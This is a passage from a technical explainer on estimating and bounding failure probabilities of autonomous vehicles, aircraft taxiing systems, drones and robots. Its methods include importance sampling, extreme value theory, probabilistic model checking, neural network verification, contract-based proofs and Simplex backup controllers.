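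The edge of the cleared area is jagged, which makes that probability hard to estimate. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary that never classifies an uncleared test as safe. An optimiser then finds every local peak in likelihood outside the boundary, and the importance sampler draws samples around each one. The second stage needs no further simulation of the car, because the network's boundary determines which samples count. In the two-dimensional experiment, the upper bound always held. For a simulated car following another, with 15 random inputs, they calculate that checking whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months by plain sampling.

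The method requires random inputs that follow a normal distribution, though *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) extends the theory to other common distributions. Monotonicity is harder to satisfy. A pedestrian who walks faster may leave the lane before the car arrives, so more speed doesn't always mean more danger. Similarly, the TaxiNet aircraft performed worse at the runway intersection than on either side of it. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't apply to such systems. Splitting has a weaker guarantee. Its estimates converge on the true value as the number of runs grows without limit, but Innes and Ramamoorthy note that there is no bound on the error for any fixed number of runs.

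### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory can produce a crash probability from data that contain no crashes. A common measure is the post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, where zero or less means a collision. The engineer records the smallest gap in each hour of driving and reverses its sign, so that the most dangerous hour has the largest value. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, explain why this helps. If the maximum of many independent values, suitably rescaled, settles into any stable distribution at all, that distribution must belong to one family:

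G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ is the location, σ the spread, and ξ the shape, which determines how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. The engineer fits the three numbers to her data, and the probability of a crash in a given hour is 1 − G(0).

The result depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. Suppose the hourly minimum gap is typically around 2 seconds, so μ = −2, and σ = 0.2. If ξ is 0.1, the crash probability is about one in 1,000 per hour. If ξ is 0, where the formula takes its limiting form exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)), it is about one in 22,000. If ξ is −0.1, the distribution ends at a gap of zero, and the crash probability is 0. A few dozen hourly values aren't enough to distinguish these three cases reliably. He and colleagues warn that fitting errors can distort the result, and that real data often don't meet the theory's assumptions.

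The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. That is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late. But if the car normally keeps a gap of 2 seconds and crashes only when its detector fails to detect a pedestrian at all, the recorded gaps contain no information about how often that happens.

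## When can failure probabilities be calculated from a model instead of sampled?

All the estimates so far come from running a simulator and counting failures. If an engineer can describe the system as a list of states, with a probability for each move from one state to the next, a program can calculate the failure probability directly. This method, called probabilistic model checking, has no sampling error, and rare failures need few extra steps. The difficulty is that someone has to supply the states and probabilities, and a camera-based detector doesn't come with either.

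### A detector as a Markov chain

The simplest model of this kind is a discrete-time Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Suppose a car's detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, independently each time, and three misses in a row cause a crash. In the language of PRISM, a standard tool for these calculations, the model is:

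```
1  dtmc
2  module detector
3    m : [0..3] init 0;
4    [] m<3 -> 0.1 : (m'=m+1) + 0.9 : (m'=0);
5    [] m=3 -> true;
6  endmodule
```

The variable m counts consecutive misses. Line 4 applies to every state before a crash. The next frame is either a miss, with probability 0.1, which adds 1 to m, or a detection, with probability 0.9, which resets m to 0. Line 5 makes a crash permanent.

The engineer then writes a query in temporal logic. "P=? [F<=3 m=3]" asks for the probability of reaching m = 3 within three frames. PRISM and similar tools, such as Storm, can answer it by working backwards. Let x_k(s) be the probability of a crash within k more frames from state s. It is 1 if the crash has already happened, and 0 if no frames remain and it hasn't. Otherwise

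x_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x_{k−1}(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. With one frame left, only a car with two misses can crash, and its probability is 0.1. With two frames left, a car with one miss has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With three left, a car with no misses has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Continuing to 30 frames gives 2.5%. If the query has no time limit, the same equation without the k's becomes a set of linear equations. Here the answer is 1, because a detector that runs for ever will eventually miss three frames in a row.

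If the detector missed only one frame in 10,000, the probability of missing all three frames would be 10⁻¹², and the recursion would still take three steps. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁴ runs to estimate that probability to within 10%. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) notes that very low probabilities can still make analyzing a model computationally intensive in practice, and that safety work can require high numerical accuracy.

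The number of states is usually a bigger problem. A model with 100 positions and 50 speeds for the car, and 100 positions and 10 speeds for a pedestrian, has five million states, and each further road user multiplies that by a thousand. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that handled chains with more than 10¹⁰ states. This was possible partly because such protocols are regular enough for a tool to store the states in compressed form. Street traffic is much less regular.

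### Errors that come in runs

The figure of 0.001 depends on the errors being independent, which is doubtful for a camera. Whatever hid the obstacle in one frame, such as glare, will often still hide it a tenth of a second later. Suppose the detector still misses 10% of frames overall, but after a miss the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.8. The probability of missing three given consecutive frames is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, which is 64 times as high. Over 30 frames, the crash probability rises from 2.5% to 36%.

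A test on separate photographs would give both detectors the same score. To tell them apart, the engineer has to measure errors on consecutive frames and record the previous result in the model's state. In this example m already records it, so only the numbers in line 4 change. After a detection, the probability of a miss falls to 1/45, which keeps the overall miss rate at 10%.

### Choices without probabilities

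Sometimes nobody can put a probability on an event. A Markov decision process allows for this by offering several actions in a state, each with its own probabilities for the next state, without specifying how often each action occurs. A rule that picks an action in every state is called a scheduler. The tool calculates the highest and lowest failure probabilities over all schedulers. For the highest, the recursion becomes

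x_k(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x_{k−1}(s′).

Suppose the errors are independent again, but the detector misses 10% of frames in shade and 30% in glare, and nobody knows when the car will encounter glare. The probability of three misses in a row then lies between 0.001 and 0.027 whatever the pattern of light, a range that statistical model checking can't produce.

The actions can also be the car's own, in which case the scheduler with the lowest failure probability is the best controller for that model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear shift towards designing controllers this way. One framework they cite includes errors in learned perception in the calculation, and its developers applied it to mobile robots and to a system that manages driver attentiveness.

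### Replacing the detector with an error table

The engineer still needs to know what probabilities to use for a neural network. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) measured them for TaxiNet, the experimental taxiing system that Fremont and colleagues had tested and retrained, and replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network's estimates are wrong.

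To build the table, they divided the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading into a few bands and ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the true values. In 7,035 of these images, the aircraft pointed straight along the taxiway. The network classified 4,748 of them correctly (67.5%), but judged the aircraft to be turned one way in 2,139 (30.4%) and the other way in 148 (2.1%). The model uses these shares as probabilities.

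The table then takes the network's place in the control loop. At each step, the model starts from the aircraft's true state s, draws an estimate y from the matching row of the table, passes it to the controller, and moves the aircraft according to the controller's command. The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y) · [the command for estimate y moves the aircraft from s to s′],

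where α(s, y) is the share of images from state s that the network labelled y, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The size of the network doesn't matter, because a larger one would have a table of the same size.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM to calculate the probabilities that an aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead would leave the taxiway or that its heading would go out of range. A query covering 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. They also used the model to evaluate a run-time guard, which checks the network's neuron values for patterns that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If the guard finds one, the system takes another picture, and after a set number of consecutive alarms it hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. The network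 was more accurate on those, and the calculated probabilities of both failures fell.

The calculated probability of a handover was very low, but the calculation assumes that alarms are independent. In the model, each picture has the same chance of passing the guard regardless of the previous result, so the probability of three alarms in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. In practice, a second picture taken a moment later shows nearly the same scene in the same light, so alarms would probably come in runs and the pilot would have to take over more often than the model predicts.

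Zeros in the table are another weakness. In 2,101 images, the aircraft was turned to one particular side and the network never judged it to be turned to the opposite side, so the table gives that mistake a probability of zero. By the zero-failure rule, those images show only that the probability is below about 0.14%, at 95% confidence. The calculation is exact for the model, but the model is only as complete as the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues call the result an average-case analysis, and their industrial partner was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities.

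### Separate tables for separate conditions

Errors come in runs partly because conditions such as lighting persist. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) therefore split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and built a table for each. The network's heading estimate was correct for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones.

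Their model has 15 states (five bands of distance and three of heading) plus an error state, which the aircraft enters if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. They calculated the probability of error over two stretches of 20 steps each. The aircraft had to start centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the results are the highest values that any such start allows:

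| Light in the two stretches | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

With a single table, the model in effect picks the lighting at random at every step, which doesn't happen on a real taxiway. Its estimate of 30.7% is ten times the true figure for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and little more than half the true figure for one that taxis only in the dark.

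To combine two stretches, Watson and colleagues summarise each with a matrix A and a list b. For each starting state, A gives the probability of ending in each safe state, and b gives the probability of error. The error probabilities over both stretches are b₁ + A₁b₂, because the aircraft either fails in the first stretch or survives it and fails in the second. Suppose an aircraft that starts a stretch centred has a 2% chance of failing, a 90% chance of ending centred and an 8% chance of ending off-centre, while one that starts off-centre has a 20% chance of failing. Over two stretches, an aircraft that starts centred has a failure probability of 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 5.4%. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds on a laptop, after which calculating the error probabilities for any sequence of bright and dark stretches took almost no extra time.

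The same method showed how much perception matters for a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car. With perfect knowledge of its position and a straight start, the car's controller could complete any track. When the model included the error table for the car's lidar network, the highest probability of failure was 33.8% on four left turns, 6.9% on four right turns and zero on four straights. The model moves the car from square to square on a coarse grid, and Watson and colleagues warn against taking the exact probabilities at face value, but the gap between left and right turns can still help identify what to retrain.

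### When the rates are uncertain

An error rate measured on a limited number of images may be wrong, and the calculated failure probability should reflect that. Suppose an engineer films 1,000 separate clips of an obstacle. The detector misses it in the first frame of 100 clips, and in 80 of those it misses it again in the second frame. The 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals are 8.2% to 12.0% for the first miss and 71% to 87% for a repeated one. Using the measured rates directly, the probability of three misses in a row is 6.4%. Using the intervals, it lies between 0.082 × 0.71² and 0.12 × 0.87², or roughly 4% and 9%. Each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined range holds with at least 90% confidence.

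For a crash that depends on only three frames, she could count the clips with three misses. Measuring the rates is more useful when the errors feed into a controller, because she can change the controller and recalculate without collecting new images.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate how uncertainty in their image counts affected the final probability. It couldn't go beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. Interval Markov models are easier to compute. Each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and at every step the calculation uses the values within those bounds that make the failure probability highest or lowest.

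Suppose that from some state a car crashes with probability between 0.01 and 0.05, has a near miss with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and continues safely with probability between 0.7 and 0.9. A near miss leads to a later crash with probability 0.2, and continuing safely never does. To find the worst case, the tool gives each outcome its minimum probability, for a total of 0.81, and assigns the remaining 0.19 to the worst outcomes first. The crash gets 0.04, which raises it to its maximum of 0.05, and the near miss gets the other 0.15, which raises it to 0.25. The highest crash probability is therefore 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.10.

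Intervals bound each rate separately, but the engineer may also know how the rates are related, perhaps that crashes are at most a tenth as common as near misses. Convex models can include such facts. They allow any set of distributions that contains every mixture of two of its members, and this property helps the tool find the worst case efficiently. In the example, adding the limit on crashes lowers the worst case from 0.10 to about 0.082.

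Dividing a continuous quantity such as distance into bands adds another source of error. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this error for a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. In its synthetic test, the probability of detecting the obstacle in each frame fell from 95% at 5 metres to 18% at 50 metres, and from 62% to 38% between 30 and 40 metres. A confidence interval for the 30 to 40 metre band covers only the average probability, so the probability at the far edge can be below the interval's lower bound.

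They therefore first compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each band, dividing the allowed error among the bands. Then they fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it changes within each band, and widen that band's interval by that amount on both sides. Wider bands contain more images, which narrows the Clopper-Pearson interval, but their intervals need more widening.

In the test, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The range of safety probabilities calculated with the widened intervals contained the simulated value at every band width. Without the widening, the range contained it only when the bands were very narrow. The proof assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much as the true detection probability. The test favoured the method because the synthetic detector followed a logistic curve, the same type of curve that Cleaveland and colleagues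 fitted. They also tried the method on the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator and report that the method's results were again conservative.

If a detector's errors come in runs, the model's state has to record whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame, or the conditions that caused the miss. Widening the probability intervals does not correct for these runs. For example, an interval of 8% to 12% for a miss in every frame excludes a detector that misses 80% of frames after a miss.

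### Calculating with the network itself

If the engineer states a probability distribution for the network's inputs, a tool can also analyse the network directly to bound the probability that its output violates a given property. Network verifiers can do this by splitting the input space into boxes and trying to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the failure probability, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

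The two-neuron network from the first section, which computes y = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), shows how the bounds tighten. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let a failure mean y > 0.8, so the true failure probability is 20%. If the tool first cuts the range at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, it can prove the two inner boxes safe but can't decide the outer two, so the failure probability lies between 0 and 50%. Halving the undecided boxes lowers the upper bound to 25%. After another halving, the tool can prove the outermost boxes unsafe, which raises the lower bound to 12.5%. One more halving raises it to 18.75%.

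Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, improve the choice of cuts by testing random inputs to see roughly where outputs change from safe to unsafe, then cutting near that boundary. They always continue with the most probable undecided box. They applied the method to nine of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. With normally distributed inputs, checking one safety property took between 47 and 386 seconds per network. For the network checked fastest, they proved that the property holds with a probability of at least 98.5%. For another, the probability lies between 92.3% and 97.2%, so a random input violates the property with a probability of at least 2.8%.

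Between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability remained undecided, which is far too much to establish a failure rate of one in a million. Running a million random inputs through such small networks would be quick and would give the probability to within about 0.14 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The calculation is slower, but it gives a bound that can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

Splitting the inputs also becomes harder as their number grows. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, while halving each of the 784 pixels in a small image gives 2⁷⁸⁴. Li and colleagues tested a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only five layers of 20 neurons, and still left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided. Those runs took 13 to 34 seconds and ignored boxes with a probability below 0.1%.

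The alternative is to split on whether each neuron is active or inactive. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, bound the probability of each case and add up the results. They asked whether networks meet a requirement with a probability of at least 95% under a stated input distribution, and allowed 120 seconds per question. For images, the distribution was one correctly classified picture plus a small amount of random noise. The table compares the better of their two versions with PV, a tool that splits the inputs. It gives the share of questions settled and the average time:

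| Networks | Inputs | Splitting inputs | Splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) |
| Language-processing networks | 30 | 42% (74 s) | 99.8% (1 s) |
| Digit classifier, six layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 10% (108 s) | 93% (27 s) |
| Image classifier, four convolutional layers with 32 channels | 3,072 | 0% (120 s) | 33% (85 s) |

In theory the method gives guaranteed bounds, but calculating the probability of each case exactly is slow when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate these probabilities by random sampling, so their answers are no longer guaranteed but have a confidence level, which is above 99.99% on nearly all the problems.

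The need for an input distribution limits both approaches more than computing time does. An engineer may be able to measure and write down the distribution for a controller with five inputs, such as distances, speeds and angles. A pedestrian detector requires a distribution over the pixels of street scenes, which is much harder to write down.

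## How can proofs and test results be combined into one guarantee?

Most autonomous systems contain some parts that an engineer can prove correct and others that she can only test. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the rule that decides when to brake may be a few lines of arithmetic, simple enough to prove correct. The distance sensors need tests, and the performance figures for the brakes may come from their manufacturer. To make one statement about the whole car, the engineer has to express all this evidence in the same form and work out how much certainty remains after combining it.

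### Contracts

A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that holds when the assumption does. A contract for a radar might assume that the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide and guarantee that the measured distance is within 0.1 metres of the true one. If the proof of the braking rule assumes a measurement that accurate, the radar's guarantee satisfies that assumption, and nobody has to analyse the two components together.

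A trace satisfies a contract if the assumption fails or the guarantee holds. The radar's assumption fails on every trace with a motorcycle ahead, so the radar satisfies its contract on those traces however wrong its readings are. An engineer can make any contract easier to satisfy by assuming more, so anyone who relies on a safety claim has to check which assumptions remain after the contracts are combined.

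Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool of the same name that attaches probabilities to contracts. They first published it in November 2025 and revised the paper a year later. The engineer describes the environment in Scenic and writes contracts for the components. She then supports each contract with one of three kinds of evidence, which gives a minimum probability that the contract holds and a confidence level for that minimum:

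- Tests: ScenicProver draws scenes from the Scenic program, simulates them and counts the runs that satisfy the contract. A Clopper-Pearson bound turns the count into a minimum probability.
- Proofs: the engineer supplies a proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. A valid proof gives a probability of 1.
- Assumptions: the engineer states a probability and a confidence level herself, perhaps from a data sheet.

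ScenicProver can translate a component into Lean only if it has no loops and consists of arithmetic and simple functions such as minimum and maximum. A braking rule meets these conditions, but for a large neural network, the engineer would in practice have to test it or make an assumption about its behavior.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the brakes work in at least 99% of runs and the distance sensing is accurate in at least 95%. In the worst case the two never fail in the same run, so their failures add up to 6%, and both work in at least 94% of runs. In general, if two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least

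p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This rule doesn't require the failures to be independent, which matters because the same rain can interfere with a laser sensor and make the road slippery. Assuming independence would raise the result only from 94% to 94.05% (0.99 × 0.95).

Each minimum also has a small chance of being wrong. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their confidence levels multiply, so two bounds at 99.9% confidence give 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. ScenicProver assumes this independence, and using the same simulations for both contracts would violate it. The combined confidence would still be at least 99.8%, because the two error chances of 0.1% add up to at most 0.2% even without independence.

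The guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows. Twenty components that each work in 99.9% of runs, at 99.9% confidence, give a system guarantee of 98% at about 98% confidence. The system's guarantee also can't exceed that of its weakest part. If the engineer assumes that the brakes work 99% of the time, more sensor testing can't raise the car's guarantee above 99%.

A different rule applies when two contracts cover different situations instead of different components. Suppose the engineer has a proof that covers 35% of scenes, and tests show that the system passes in at least 95% of the others. The probability for all scenes is then at least

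0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.95 = 96.75%.

Vin and colleagues call this a weak merge. The 95% has to come from the scenes the proof doesn't cover, which are likely to be the harder ones. If the system passed in 95% of all scenes, including every scene in the proved 35%, it would pass in only 92.3% of the rest.

ScenicProver draws scenes from the whole distribution and counts those that meet the proof's assumptions as passes without simulating them. This saves time only if the starting conditions show whether the proof applies, for example when its assumptions are about the weather and the width of the car ahead, and neither changes during the run.

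### A braking car and a drone

Vin and colleagues tried the method on two simulated systems, each with eight hours of simulation:

| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes covered by proof | 35% | 53% |
| Minimum probability, proof and tests | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Minimum probability, baseline | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Confidence level | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| What the baseline tested | Distance sensing | The whole drone |
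| Contracts assumed without tests | Radar, laser, speedometer, brakes | Satellite positioning, visual positioning, response to commands in wind |

The car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a camera each measure the distance, and a filter takes the median. The radar sometimes reads too high when the car ahead is narrow, and the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow. If at least two readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, the median is too. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the readings are 20.1, 19.95 and 27, the median is 20.1. In good weather behind a wide car, the assumed radar and laser contracts therefore imply that the median is accurate, whatever the camera reports.

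The researchers proved in Lean what the median filter computes, that the car brakes fully when the measured distance is too short, and that these contracts together ensure the 5-metre gap. The last proof also assumes that both cars drive at no more than 5.4 metres per second, about cycling speed. The researchers assumed that full braking slows the car by the expected amount with a probability of at least 99%. The tests gave a minimum probability of 95.59% for accurate sensing, and subtracting 1 percentage point for the brakes gives a combined minimum of 94.59%.

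ScenicProver beat the baseline's eight-hour result in 15 minutes. Longer testing wouldn't have helped the baseline much, because its sensing was accurate in 93.88% of runs. After the subtraction for the brakes, its guarantee could only approach 92.9%.

The comparison is less favourable to ScenicProver than it looks. According to the generated reports, the baseline tested only the sensing and relied on the same brake assumption and the same proofs about the braking rule, although the paper describes it as testing the whole system. A test of the whole car would have counted how often it came within 5 metres. One wrong reading needn't bring a car that close, so such a test might have given a figure above 91.55%, and perhaps above 94.59%.

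The counts in these reports are also inconsistent. Outside the proved scenes, the sensing failed in 197 of 3,643 completed runs, or 5.4%. If it never failed in the proved scenes, the overall failure rate would be about 3.5%, and the baseline's 3,594 completed runs should have contained roughly 130 failures. They contained 220, far more than chance can explain. The baseline runs alone imply, with 99.9% confidence, that the probability of accurate sensing is at most about 95%, which contradicts the minimum of 95.59%. Either the assumed sensor contracts don't always hold in the simulator, or the two analyses didn't sample the same mix of scenes.

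The drone example has a proper baseline. The drone must fly along a wall in wind without coming within 1 metre of the wall or the floor, and must move closer whenever it is far from either. It combines satellite positioning with a camera-based method that tracks features on the ground. The assumed contracts limit each sensor's error to 0.3 metres when satellite reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 metres per second. The baseline ran 1,752 simulations of the whole drone, and the combined analysis ran 1,738 in the harder conditions, all without a failure. Including the scenes covered by the proof, ScenicProver counted 3,718 passes for the combined analysis.

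Here the proof helped about as much as doubling the number of tests would have. Proving 53% of the scenes cuts the upper bound on the failure probability to 47% of its former value, from 0.39% to 0.19%. A thousandfold reduction would require proving 99.9% of the scenes. The gain also depends on the assumed contracts. If they failed to prevent violations in just 0.4% of the proved scenes, the true minimum would be no better than the baseline's.

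The researchers spent significant time writing the braking proofs by hand. For the drone, the AI coding assistant Claude Code wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by the AI would make a proof fail but would not weaken the guarantee. Neither system contained a trained detector, and the simulated sensors just added errors to the true position or distance. The case studies therefore test the method of combining evidence more than a learning-enabled system.

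### Reusing runs on longer routes

ScenicProver divides a system into components, while *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) divides a route into four types of segment: straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts. The method simulates each type separately and uses the recorded traces to estimate how a car will do on routes that nobody has simulated. Four sets of traces can provide estimates for all 1,024 possible sequences of five segments. Watson and colleagues combined stretches of taxiway in a similar way, but they used a table of states and error rates instead of working directly from traces.

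The car's failure rate on one segment depends on how it enters that segment. Suppose engineers simulate an intersection on its own and start 30% of the runs at high speed. The car fails in 20% of the fast runs and 5% of the slower ones, so its overall failure rate is 9.5%. If 60% of cars arrive at high speed after a straight road, the engineers can reuse the same runs by counting the fast ones twice as much and the slow ones 4/7 as much. The failure rate at the intersection on that route is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%. If the car also passes the straight road in 95% of runs, it completes both segments in 0.95 × 0.86, or about 82%, of runs.

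This is importance sampling applied to entry conditions. Real entry states combine many continuous quantities, such as speed and position. Pomalapally and colleagues therefore estimate how common each state is by using kernel density estimation, which smooths recorded values into a continuous distribution. They also divide the specification into parts so that each segment can contribute to a requirement that covers the whole route.

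They checked the results on seven routes and four requirements about speed and steering. For each of the 28 combinations, they compared their estimate with one from 1,000 simulations of the complete route. The two estimates differed by 3.9 percentage points on average and by less than 5 points in 20 cases. The largest difference was 11.6 points, for a steering requirement on a route with three segments in random order, where the method gave 42.6% and the complete simulations gave 31.0%.

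With 1,000 runs, chance errors in the complete simulations are usually below 3 percentage points, too small to explain the larger gaps. On the five routes with a fixed order of segments, the method also tended to make the car look safer than the complete simulations did. It gave a higher probability of meeting the two safety requirements in nine of ten comparisons, once by nearly 8 points.

The method produces estimates with no confidence bound on the combined result. It also assumes that the controller's next action depends only on the current state. This assumption fails if the controller uses stored information from earlier camera frames and the recorded state omits that information. The separate runs must also include the states in which the car enters each segment on the full route. If the car can leave a roundabout at an angle that never occurs in the separate intersection runs, the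 method has no intersection trace to reweight.

The method saves time by reusing traces. With 15 minutes of simulation for each type of segment, it produced 14.6 times as many traces on average as simulating the complete route for 15 minutes, partly because the segments ran in parallel. Across the 28 comparisons, its estimates then differed from its own results by an average of 2.9 points, while estimates from the complete simulations differed from theirs by 3.9 points. When both methods had the same total computing time, the differences were nearly equal, at 3.8 and 3.9 points. The engineer might as well simulate the whole route and get a proper bound if she has only one to check, but reused traces can quickly show her where to look when she has hundreds of routes early in development.

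### When three methods disagree

Combining evidence only makes sense if all of it describes the same system. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked this by measuring in three ways how often a robot at Bristol succeeds in handing an object to a person who is cooperative and knows what to do. Araiza-Illan and colleagues generated tests for the same task. A model in PRISM gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%. In simulation, 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded.

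The simulated robot had dropped the object in about a fifth of the runs, a failure missing from the PRISM model. But a separate hardware test found only three drops in 100 attempts, so the simulator was wrong too. Most failures with the volunteers happened instead because the robot didn't register that the person was pulling on the object or misjudged where the person's hand was.

The researchers gave the simulator more realistic physical properties. They also lowered the minimum force of the simulated person's pull from 5 newtons to 1, adjusting it until the failure rate looked right. The success rate in simulation rose to 87.8% (439 of 500 runs).

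The researchers first corrected the PRISM model by replacing their guesses about sensor errors with the measured rates, but the predicted success rate stayed at nearly 100%. The model let the robot reread its sensors until they all agreed, so a single error did no harm. The measured rates were per handover, not per reading, so the researchers then allowed each sensor only one result per handover, and the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the 2% drop rate from the volunteer tests lowered it to 88.2%, and adding a rare software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

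The three methods' final estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but that agreement is weak evidence that 88% is correct, because the researchers had adjusted both models with data from the same 100 handovers. If the handovers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the real success rate would be 80% to 94%. That is enough to conclude that the robot meets the 60% success rate they set for research use and misses the 95% they set for a factory, but the two models add little to that conclusion.

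The comparison was more useful for finding mistakes. The software crash appeared in only one of 500 simulations, when the program that plans the arm's movements didn't respond in time and the robot's code couldn't handle the error. A fault that rare probably wouldn't have appeared in the 100 handovers with volunteers.

The researchers didn't reconcile the three methods' results for the seven other requirements. One was that the robot must hand over the object if the person is ready. The robot met this requirement in 90% of the tests with volunteers and in all the relevant simulations, while the PRISM model gave 88%. The simulation result was higher because its check counted the person as ready only when the robot's sensors reported it, which ruled out sensor errors by definition.

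### Proved backup controllers

Engineers can also design the system so that its safety depends less on the part they can't verify. One example is the Simplex architecture, which *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes as widely adopted in control applications. A fast but unproved controller normally runs the system, while a monitor checks the system's state and switches to a simpler backup before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers then need proofs about the backup and the switching rule, but not about the main controller, which can be a neural network of any size.

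*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes such a rule for drones. At fixed intervals of length Δ, the monitor calculates every state the system could reach within 2Δ, whatever the main controller does. If any of these states is outside the safe region, the backup takes over. Looking two intervals ahead gives the backup time to act at least once before the system can leave the safe region. The main controller takes over again when the system is far enough inside that region.

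For the car and the pedestrian, a state is safe if full braking would still stop the car at least 2.5 metres away. Suppose the pedestrian is standing still in the lane, the car approaches at 10 metres per second, and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the main controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for 0.2 seconds. The car then covers 2.1 metres, reaches 10.6 metres per second, and needs another 7.0 metres to stop. With the 2.5-metre margin, the monitor therefore has to switch to the backup when the pedestrian is about 11.6 metres away. If the monitor ran only every half second, it would have to switch at 24.6 metres, and the cautious backup would drive more of the time.

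Desai and colleagues prove that the system never leaves the safe region if three main conditions hold. The backup must keep the system in that region for as long as the backup is in control, the monitor and the backup must run on schedule, and control must return to the main controller only when no action could take the system out of the region within 2Δ. In one test, a drone flew between four points in 10 seconds on average with the unproved main controller alone, but it sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 seconds with switching.

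The researchers then simulated 104 hours of flight, about 1,500 kilometres. The backup took control 109 times, avoiding potential failures, and the main controllers flew for more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash the monitor had switched correctly, but the operating system hadn't run the backup in time. The crashes don't contradict the theorem, because the computer didn't meet its second condition. Desai and colleagues believe an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes, but they left that for later work.

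The proof also assumes that the drone's position estimate is accurate to within a fixed error, that its obstacle map is complete, and that the obstacles don't move. A car has to find pedestrians with a trained detector. The architecture removes the need to verify the learned controller, but learned perception must still be verified, because if the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor registers no danger and the backup doesn't take over.

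Proving that the backup is safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) outlines the general approach, in which the system keeps calculating what the backup would do from its current position and can always fall back on the latest path it found to be safe. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks flying groups of simulated F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

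A backup can also strengthen a probability claim. Suppose tests show that the main system fails to prevent an accident in one dangerous situation out of 1,000, and a separate backup fails equally often. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that multiplying the two rates to claim one in a million is wrong, because the failures aren't independent. A situation in which one system fails is probably difficult for the other as well.

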